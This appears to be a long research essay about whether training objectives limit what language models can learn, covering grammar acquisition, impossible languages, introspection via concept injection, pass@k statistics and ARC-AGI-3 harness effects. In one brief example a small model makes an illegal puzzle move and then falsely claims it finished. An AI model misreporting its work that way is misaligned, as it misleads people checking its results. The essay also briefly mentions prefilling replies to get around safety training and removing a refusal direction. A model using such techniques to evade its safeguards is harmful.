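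Open problems also test a model without leakage, because no training text contains the solution. Zhang notes that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, although he thinks the AI was still combining ideas from the existing literature. The result was new, but training on mathematical text rewards the skills needed to reach it. A model can therefore work out an answer that has been removed from its training data, if enough of the method remains.

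### Learning grammar from indirect evidence

Linguists have argued for decades about a similar problem in children. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, an English speaker moves "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. Simple sentences such as "The man will leave" fit this rule, but they also fit the wrong rule of moving the first auxiliary verb, which would be "did" in the longer sentence. By one estimate, sentences that distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, yet children use the right rule by about the age of five. According to the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, associated with Noam Chomsky, children must therefore have an innate bias towards the right kind of rule.

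In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural networks need a built-in bias to learn four kinds of grammatical rule for which children are thought to have too little evidence. They trained models on 10 million to 100 million words, and the smaller sets were mostly transcribed speech. Most estimates of how many words a child hears by age five fall in the lower half of this range.

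Yang and colleagues distinguish direct evidence (examples of the construction itself) from indirect evidence (examples of related constructions). For instance, a learner might use questions that begin with "who" or "what" to work out how English moves a topic to the front of a sentence, because both constructions move a phrase to the left. The researchers varied how much direct evidence the training text contained. Their neural models did better than chance after only 10 million words, but as the amount of text grew, they improved less efficiently than children do. Neither the amount of text nor the amount of direct evidence could fully explain the difference.

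Doing better than chance is an easy test to pass. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study with stricter tests, in which models trained on 10 million to 100 million words failed to learn two of the restrictions on forming questions. Still, Yang and colleagues' own results weaken the argument that a learner must have innate grammar to generalize beyond the examples it has seen.

They also show why filtering may fail to remove a general rule. A model that represents how phrases fit together can predict many ordinary sentences better, so training favors that representation even when one construction is missing. As a by-product, the model also applies it to the missing construction. Similarly, the transformer kept matching a's with b's in strings that its training data never contained.

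### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

Chomsky thinks an innate universal grammar limits the languages that people can learn, so he also predicts that a system without one would not have the same limits. He and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT and similar programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, 2025, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*).

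The rules of human languages depend on how words group into phrases. An "impossible" language might instead have rules that depend on counting, such as putting "not" at the start of a sentence with an even number of words and at the end of one with an odd number.

In 2024, Kallini and colleagues tested the prediction in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small GPT-2 models on English and several altered versions of it. They concluded that the models learned real English more easily. Bowers and Mitchell object that only two of the altered languages were clearly harder to learn. One put the words of every sentence in random order, and the other scrambled them in a fixed way that depended on the sentence's length. The models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

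We learn little about the models from the randomly shuffled data, because shuffling adds randomness that no learner can predict, which raises the lowest possible loss. Ten different words can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so shuffling a ten-word sentence can add up to about 21.8 bits (log₂ 3,628,800) to its entropy.

A fixed scramble is a better test because it can be reversed exactly, which leaves the entropy of the whole sentence unchanged. A perfect predictor would have the same total loss on the scrambled text as on English, so if a model does worse, the cause is how it learns. But Bowers and Mitchell point out that using a different scramble for each sentence length amounts to several languages at once, which any learner would probably find harder. So the result could reflect a general preference for simplicity instead of a human-like one.

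Bowers and Mitchell also cite studies in which models learned partly or fully reversed text about as well as normal text. They argue that success with some impossible languages counts against language models as models of human learning, while difficulty with others is to be expected, because every learner does badly on some kinds of data. Their argument is reasonable if people cannot learn these languages. The human evidence that Wang and Ma discuss in a later study, mainly from brain imaging, suggests that a brain area important for speech becomes less engaged when people deal with unreal grammars. This does not show that people cannot learn them.

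Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, repeated the comparison with two altered versions of English, one that reversed every sentence and one that used the counting rule to place "NOT" at the start or end. They trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 simple generated sentences and then on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words. The table gives the final losses in nats per token (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

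| Training text | English | Counting rule | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| BabyLM | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

On BabyLM, the counting rule made almost no difference to the loss. Compared with normal English, the final loss was slightly lower and the lowest loss during training was slightly higher. Reversed English was harder, with a final loss 26% above that of normal English.

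Wang and Ma trained only one model per condition, so they can't tell how much the losses would vary between runs. They recommend at least five runs per condition before drawing firm conclusions. The loss gap for the counting rule on generated sentences is also suspiciously large. A model that knew English equally well but treated the position of "NOT" as a coin toss would add at most one bit of loss per sentence, or about 0.1 of the table's units per word in a six-word sentence. The measured gap was 0.80 per token, so something else in the set-up probably contributed.

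Comparing losses measures only how easily a model learns a language with a given amount of training, so the higher loss on reversed English doesn't show that the model could never learn it. Longer training might close the gap, since reversal preserves the entropy of a sentence and the earlier studies found that models can handle reversed text well.

Wang and Ma ran the same tests on LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, and found much smaller differences between the three languages. Both kinds of network trained on the same text to reduce the same loss, so if the contrast holds up in repeated runs, it must come from the architecture or from how it trains. The training objective would then not explain why a language is harder for one model to learn than for another.

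## Introspection as a test of the claim

Introspection means reporting one's internal states by drawing on those states rather than guessing from general knowledge. No stage of ordinary training seems to reward it, so it is a natural test of whether the lack of an incentive to learn an ability shows that a model lacks that ability.

A correct self-description is not enough to show introspection, because a chatbot that calls itself a transformer may only be repeating its training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

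- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence must run inside the model. A model that works out its state by rereading its own earlier answers is doing something that any reader could do.
- The model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it puts this into words.

The last condition is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" because answers to such questions usually begin that way, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The answer would be true even though the model never registered what it was thinking. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this condition.

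*Introspection Adapters* separates reports about current states from reports about learned habits. Current states make a cleaner test of introspection, because a model could describe its habits without examining itself. For example, researchers have fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. If fine-tuning led a model to treat the assistant as a gambler, the model would write the assistant's bets and self-description to match, as it would for a gambler in a novel.

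### Why models might lack it

People wrote almost all of the text that a model learns to predict. When a diarist describes her mood, the next words depend on her state of mind, and the model's activations do not help predict them unless her mind and the model happen to work alike. Self-knowledge would therefore not reduce the model's loss in pretraining. Preference training compares finished answers, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code checks results. Neither method checks a model's statements about its activations against the activations.

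*Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, an online post, adds that imitation may even teach models not to introspect. When training text describes a mind, the correct prediction is what the text's author would say, regardless of what the model could observe in itself. The post gives the example that models answer wrongly when asked how many tokens a sentence contains, although the count seems a basic fact about their input. This is weak evidence because, as one reply to the post objects, it is unclear that training ever rewarded exact counts, so the model may have no number to report.

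The same post suggests an incentive that the argument overlooks. A reasoning model sometimes faces questions that are too hard for it. It could memorise which questions it can answer, but noticing that it has no answer might be more efficient. If writing "I don't know this" in its working leads to a better final answer, reinforcement learning will strengthen whatever produced the remark. The post offers no experiment, and the skill may not require introspection. Lindsey describes a case study in which one mechanism determined whether a model knew of a person or thing, and it seemed to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about them. A model could therefore learn to say it doesn't know by recognising unfamiliar names, without checking its own attempt to answer.

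Predicting text may reward something closer to introspection. People who type the wrong word often correct themselves, so a model predicts better if it can detect that a word was unexpected. It could recompute what it should have expected, or look up the prediction it stored at the earlier position. Lindsey suggests that some models look up the stored prediction, which involves reading their own past states.

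Introspection could also be a by-product, built from parts that training rewarded for other reasons, as some features inside models may be.

### Predicting one's own answers

Early experiments tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second letter of their answer to a given prompt would be, and had them reply at once, without writing out the answer first. They fine-tuned Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, on facts about its own answers, and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama.

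On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%, so the advantage didn't depend on one model being more capable. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% as the researchers added more examples.

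Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although its training had included no questions about the new behaviour.

The proposed explanation is self-simulation, in which a model asked for the second letter of its answer computes the answer internally and then finds the letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a story in one step.

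If that is right, the result has little bearing on the argument from missing incentives. Text prediction rewards both answering a prompt and finding a letter in a word, and the fine-tuning directly rewarded combining the two skills. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, also question the comparison between models. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it may predict its own behaviour best even without special access to its internal states. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning.

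For pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. For the other measure, they asked the model about the sentences, for example which was better English. If model A can consult its own probabilities, its answers should follow those probabilities more closely than the probabilities of a near twin, such as the same model trained from different random weights.

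In the first experiment, a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on choosing the more likely next word, gave the same result. This is good evidence that these models have no special access to their own linguistic knowledge, but it leaves open whether a model can report other internal states.

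Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that more recent models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, without any fine-tuning for the task (p = 0.021). But the paper did not compare nearly identical models, so the objection about similarity still applies.

A related kind of test has the same weakness. Researchers used Llama's activations to label sentences, and the model learned from examples in its prompt to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that a simple classifier did at least as well using only the input words. When they computed labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. Its earlier success had therefore not required access to its activations.

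### Inserting a concept into the activations

Lindsey avoided these problems by changing the model's internal state himself. To find a direction for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the bread direction to the activations at one layer. The text was the same on every trial, so the model could not tell from it whether he had injected anything.

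A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is far below 20%.

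In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he injected the matching concept before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting it afterwards had no similar effect. The model evidently compared the word with its stored earlier activations.

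Training could have rewarded this ability, because users sometimes write part of a chatbot's reply themselves to get around its safety training, and developers train models to resist this. The ability to detect an injected concept is harder to explain, because no one had injected concepts during training.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed, and removed it before asking the question. To answer, the model therefore had to rely on traces in its stored activations.

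With the plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and included the summary of Lindsey's results. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

These figures are probabilities the model gave to the next word, not shares of written answers. Someone counting only written answers under the plain prompt would need roughly 40,000 with an injection and 40,000 without to have a good chance of telling 0.3% from 0.2%.

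Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers. After an injection, "yes" came close to 100% at around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. The model therefore carried information about the injection that its answers mostly did not reflect.

The document didn't always help. In Llama 70B, it reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Prompt wording can hide many other abilities too, but here it made the difference between almost no effect and a large one.

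### The stage of training that made the difference

Lindsey also tested base models, which often reported injected thoughts when there were none. No base model did better than chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same in the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials that had one and 42.3% of trials that didn't.

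They tested a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model after each stage of training to find out when the ability appears. The base model and the model after supervised fine-tuning could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. After preference training, false alarms fell to about zero and the model detected some of the injections.

The method of preference training was direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its loss for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r is

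−log σ(β[(log π(c) − log π₀(c)) − (log π(r) − log π₀(r))]),

where π is the probability under the current model, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference copy, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Imitating the chosen answers uses only −log π(c), so it involves no comparison.

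Macar and colleagues fine-tuned the supervised Olmo model in several ways, using 5,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A negative figure means the model reported injections more often when there were none than when there were.

| Further training | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the chosen answers | −13.5 |
| Imitating them, with a penalty for moving far from the original model | −15.6 |
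| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference copy | +12.8 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The ability therefore depended on comparing good answers with bad ones, since good answers alone did not produce it. It did not depend on the subject of the examples, because training on any one subject area gave a positive difference, and so did leaving any one out. No one had selected the data to teach models to detect injections, so the ability seems to be a side effect of learning which answers people prefer.

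The effect was small. The released Olmo model had a difference of 9.8 points after DPO, and it both detected and correctly named the concept in 3.5% of injected trials.

Post-training can also hide the ability. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, and detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. They also trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts they had not used to train it, without adding false alarms.

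It is less clear whether preference training taught the ability or elicited it. The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found was much weaker in the base model, which suggests that the training taught it. But 5,000 pairs is little training, and a base model might already respond to unusual activations without connecting them to the answer "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest comparing base and post-trained models with their method, which could help settle the question.

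Training a model directly on the task also works, although the result is not evidence of what ordinary training produces. Macar and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model that detected up to 95.5% of injections. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) used direct training in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* because models with a billion parameters had failed to locate injections without it.

### How the detection works

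Macar and colleagues traced the detection in Gemma to two groups of features, which they called gates and evidence carriers.

The gates are in the later layers and push the model towards "no". They are most active when no one has injected anything, so "no" is the default answer. The evidence carriers are mostly in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as the activations move further in a particular direction. Some respond to specific subjects, such as geology, and others to general features of conversation. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates and the model can answer "yes".

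The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they injected a concept but reset the main gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from a trial with an injection into one without, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism, but not all of it.

Naming the concept relies mainly on different parts of the model than detecting it does. Naming is easier to explain, since adding a direction for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread". Detection requires the model to respond to a mismatch between its activations and the conversation.

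Lindsey suggests that this is a form of anomaly detection. Injected concepts never appeared in training, so he reasons that the mechanism must have developed for another purpose. It might help a model detect text that doesn't fit its context. Some of the evidence carriers respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in informal writing, which is slight evidence for this idea. No one has yet traced which training examples produced the circuit.

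### The sceptics' explanations

Two results count against the simplest alternative, that an injection makes a model say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Macar and colleagues found that for 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tested, the model detected both the difference between the two concepts and its exact opposite. If detection depended on a single direction that encouraged "yes", the model could have detected at most one of the two.

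Questions closer to the original leave some doubt. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They also asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection. At many layers it said "yes" as often as when asked about itself, so some apparent detection was a bias from that kind of prompt. Even at one of the best layers, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. But at the best layers it reported injected thoughts more often than it gave any of the false answers, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

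Hahami and colleagues inject a vector into one of ten sentences and ask the model which one. Because this isn't a yes-or-no question, a general tendency to say "yes" can't help the model answer correctly.

Alternatively, the injection may make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought lets it do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues tried a prompt that penalised mentioning any concept, and their models still detected injections without false alarms.

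A model might also infer from its own strange output that a concept had been injected. Lindsey counted only reports that came before the model mentioned the concept, which makes this unlikely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ruled it out by keeping the text the same and removing the injection before they asked the model about it.

The experiments have not refuted the objection that a model detects only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials without injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish injection from prompt manipulation, although the evidence was in the prompt.

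Lederman and Mahowald's results also suggest that a model can detect an injection without access to its content and then guess the concept. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concept. Having the models output the injected word before the question also raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection.

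Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder's answers carried more information about which concept they had injected. They gave the model a list of nine concepts and measured how much its choice revealed, out of a maximum of log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The choices carried 0.61 bits under the plain prompt and 1.05 bits with the added document. They accept, however, that the concept may only have persisted in the activations, without the model recognising it as its own state.

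Singh and colleagues argue that better accuracy alone would not show that a model introspects. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number crossed a threshold could be right every time without representing its own states as states. They want evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the model. They also note that a real monitor might identify the content of a state but not its source, so failing their test doesn't prove that a model lacks introspection.

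The evidence shows that some models can report a change in their activations that they could not have read in the text. On the successful trials, their reports meet Lindsey's first three conditions, at least as reports that something has changed. The evidence does not establish that they meet his fourth condition, or that models can examine their own thoughts in general.

### What the missing incentive could and could not predict

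Even a general alarm is a problem for the argument from missing incentives. No training example rewarded a model for reporting an injection, so if the argument were right, models should do no better than chance, but several did better than chance after preference training.

The moderate "only" claim is that everything a model learns lowers the loss somewhere in training. Whether reporting injections refutes it depends on how we count abilities. If reporting injections is a separate ability, it is a counterexample, because it never lowered any loss. If it is a special case of noticing that something doesn't fit, the claim survives, because that broader ability probably did lower the loss. But then a sceptic can't use the claim to rule out an ability that training never rewarded, since it may be a special case of one that training did reward.

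The argument is more useful for predicting what models will find difficult than what they cannot learn. Even under the best settings, Opus 4.1 failed on about 80% of injected trials. Models often named the wrong concept, and Song and colleagues found no special access to linguistic knowledge. Similarly, the training objective helped predict which ciphers models would find hard.

The results also depended on which version of a model the researchers tested. Olmo showed no ability to detect injections before preference training, and someone who tested only that version might have taken this as confirmation of the argument. Knowing the objective of the next stage, DPO, would not have corrected the mistake, because DPO rewards only a preference between answers. The later reinforcement learning stage rewards a model for knowing when it doesn't know, but this cannot explain how Olmo first acquired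 the ability, which appeared before that stage began.

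## What repeated failure on a test can show

A tester who tried only the plain prompt in the introspection experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder could easily have seen a hundred failures in a row and missed an ability that a longer prompt brought out. Many claims about what models cannot do rest on failures like these. How much the failures show depends on how many attempts the tester made, how varied they were, and whether the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

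### Why one success can outweigh many failures

Suppose a model without a calculator correctly multiplies two four-digit numbers that never appeared together in its training data. The answer has seven or eight digits, so a lucky guess is extremely unlikely, and the model must have some way of working out the product. We learn much less from a wrong answer, because saying that the model can't multiply such numbers is a claim about every prompt, permitted tool and number of attempts.

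In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott applies this reasoning to models trained only on text. Trott had expected some questions about the physical world to require physical experience. If a text-only model answers such a question, then answering it evidently doesn't require that experience. If the model fails, the failure is consistent with Trott's expectation but doesn't prove it. Trott adds that a model may succeed by a different method from the one people use, so a success shows that the model can do the task but not how.

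A success shows that a model can do a task only if neither luck nor memory can explain it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model guessing at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Memory can be harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test made up of unfamiliar computer games, 25 of them public. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. It therefore keeps the games it uses for official scores private.

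A single success also does not meet Harding and Sharadin's proposed definition, which requires a model to succeed reliably. But once a tester has found conditions that work, they can easily repeat them and measure how often the model succeeds. After a failure, it is much less obvious what to try next.

### How many failures are enough

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

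pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a success rate of 0.1%, a model will fail almost every time someone tries it. But in 1,000 attempts,

pass@1,000 = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63,

so it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same formula shows what a run of failures can rule out. Suppose a model fails n times and never succeeds. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this, we look for the p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

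(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model fails all of a hundred attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 3%. After a thousand failures with no successes, it is about 0.3%. More failures lower this limit but never bring it to zero.

Whether the remaining chance of success matters depends on how the model will be used. A customer who asks once can ignore a success rate of 0.1%, but the same rate makes success almost certain for someone who can run the model 10,000 times and check each answer automatically.

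### Why the attempts may count for less

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often false. If developers switch off the randomness in a model's choice of tokens, the model will normally give the same answer every time, so a thousand attempts provide no more evidence than one. Even with random sampling, all the attempts may fail for the same reason, such as a confusing prompt or an answer format that the checking program rejects. The 3/n limit then applies only to that prompt and format.

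Problems also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance per attempt on half the problems in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is 0.1%, as in the example above. But after 1,000 attempts at each problem, it will have solved about 43% of them rather than 63%, because extra attempts don't help with the impossible half. Testers therefore have to calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results.

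The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. If one of 1,000 possible prompts always works and the others never do, a tester who picks one at random for each attempt has a success rate of 0.1%, and a 74% chance of seeing only failures in 300 attempts. The tester could correctly report that the average success rate is probably below 1%, although anyone who knew the right prompt would succeed every time. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more on any of the prompts, the tester would need about 300 attempts at each, or 300,000 in all.

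Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove a general result of this kind. If a tester wants to know a model's error rate in each of m unrelated settings to within ε, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to

m/ε².

In their proof, the model behaves in each setting like a slightly biased coin. Finding which way a coin leans takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, and tossing one coin gives no information about the others. With m = 1,000 settings and a margin ε of five percentage points, m/ε² is 400,000, before multiplying by a constant. When every attempt fails, the tester needs fewer attempts, because 3/n shrinks faster than the usual margin of error. But the number needed still grows in proportion to the number of settings.

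Testing is easier when the same questions come up in several settings, because the tester can draw one shared pool of questions and weight each question differently for each setting. Wu and colleagues show that the amount of testing needed then depends mainly on how well the pool covers the settings, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. This helps with school tests that have many questions in common, for example, but not with different wordings of a prompt, unless the tester has some reason to think that the model treats them alike.

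Another of their theorems concerns abilities that work like rules, such as adding any two numbers correctly. They consider simple programs that output yes or no for each of 2^n possible inputs, and ask how many inputs a tester must try to count the yeses. A program might output yes only within one short block of inputs, at an unknown place. A tester who never tries an input in that block can't distinguish this program from one that always outputs no. With 134 million possible inputs and a block of 2,001, even trying 16,000 well-chosen inputs isn't enough to reliably count the yeses to within 1,000.

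Wu and colleagues count a yes as a mistake, so their theorem limits how well testing can certify that a model is nearly always right. If a yes counts as a success instead, the same proof limits how well testing can certify that a model never succeeds. This limit is a worst case, and real models' successes are rarely confined to one arbitrary block. But a tester can't rule that out from the model's answers alone and needs some knowledge of how the model works.

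### One test with two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model. Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful player finishes a level in h actions and the model needs a, the model gets (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries one fifteenth of the weight. A model that finished the first level of every game in three times as many actions as a person would score

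1/9 × 1/15 ≈ 0.7%.

The best models scored under 1% in March 2026, but a model could get such a score after completing a fifth of the levels.

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories, using features the developer built for the model. The table shows the scores of several OpenAI models on the private games.

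| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The first score comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, the July score from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the GPT-6 Astra scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's announcement of the November results.

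Each of the last two rows compares one model under two set-ups. The weights are the same in both, so GPT-6.2 Astra's failures in the standard set-up can't show that it lacked the ability to solve those games. More reasoning in the standard set-up would not have revealed this. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% there at the maximum reasoning setting, while the adapted set-up gave 96.7% even at the lowest.

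The rise from 0.2% to 70.3% in the standard column has a different explanation, because that column compares successive models. OpenAI trained new models between March and November, so the later scores don't show that GPT-5.4 had a latent ability to solve the games. It may have had some, but no one reported a score for it with the adapted set-up. The later models may be more capable, or OpenAI may have trained them on similar games, which the ARC Prize Foundation had warned that developers could do. Either way, the March result was a poor guide to what language models could do in November.

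Comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would mix up the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the set-up. The Decoder explains that GPT-5.6 had its reasoning discarded after every action, and OpenAI reported a much better result for it after turning on the features that preserve reasoning. On the standard set-up alone, the score still rose by a very large amount between the two models, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

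The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly right. The harness, meaning the software around a model, explains the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. But as ARC Prize describes it, the adapted version gives the model no information about the games and only lets it keep more of its own work. ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard set-up compares models on equal terms, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the tools its developer provides. Anyone claiming that a model can't do something has to consider the higher score.

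Some harnesses do supply part of the ability. In March 2026, researchers wrote one for a few of the public games, using strategies they had worked out themselves. With it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The success showed that the model could read the grid and control the game, so its earlier failure had some other cause. But the researchers had contributed some of the strategy, which is why the improvement didn't carry over.

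### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published one of the best-known claims of inability. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger or smaller. Critics concentrated on two of them:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disc can move at a time, and no disc may sit on a smaller one. With N discs, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
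- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. They had up to 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. This happened at around eight discs on the Tower of Hanoi and mostly at only three pairs on River Crossing. Near this point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

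Twenty-five failures rule out only success rates above about 11%. A follow-up test shows why this matters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight discs with random sampling switched off, but succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with it on. At that rate, ten attempts would have about an 87% chance of including a correct solution. The model still failed at nine discs, so sampling raised the limit but did not remove it.

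#### Output limits and accumulated errors

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models were reaching their token limit. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a full solution for 15 discs would take some 330,000. This is a good objection to the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those with more than 12 discs. But listing the moves for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit and argues that they often cut their answers short, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

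Length doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles either, because the models made mistakes long before it could have stopped them. At eight discs, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a similar example from a small model, Qwen3-4B, which made an illegal move at step 23 of a 127-move solution, continued, and ended with a claim that it had finished.

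But accuracy can fall sharply even if a model hasn't reached a limit of its understanding. Suppose it gets each move right 99.73% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of a perfect solution is then 71% for seven discs, 50% for eight, 25% for nine, 6% for ten and 0.4% for eleven. This would look like a collapse on a graph, even though the model would be just as good at each move in the larger puzzles.

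A constant error rate per move can't fully explain these failures. If the first mistake comes at around move 40, the model makes roughly one error every 40 moves. At that rate, it would solve only about 46% of five-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the study, solved nearly all of them. Its accuracy on each move must therefore have fallen as the number of discs grew.

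#### Puzzles with no solution

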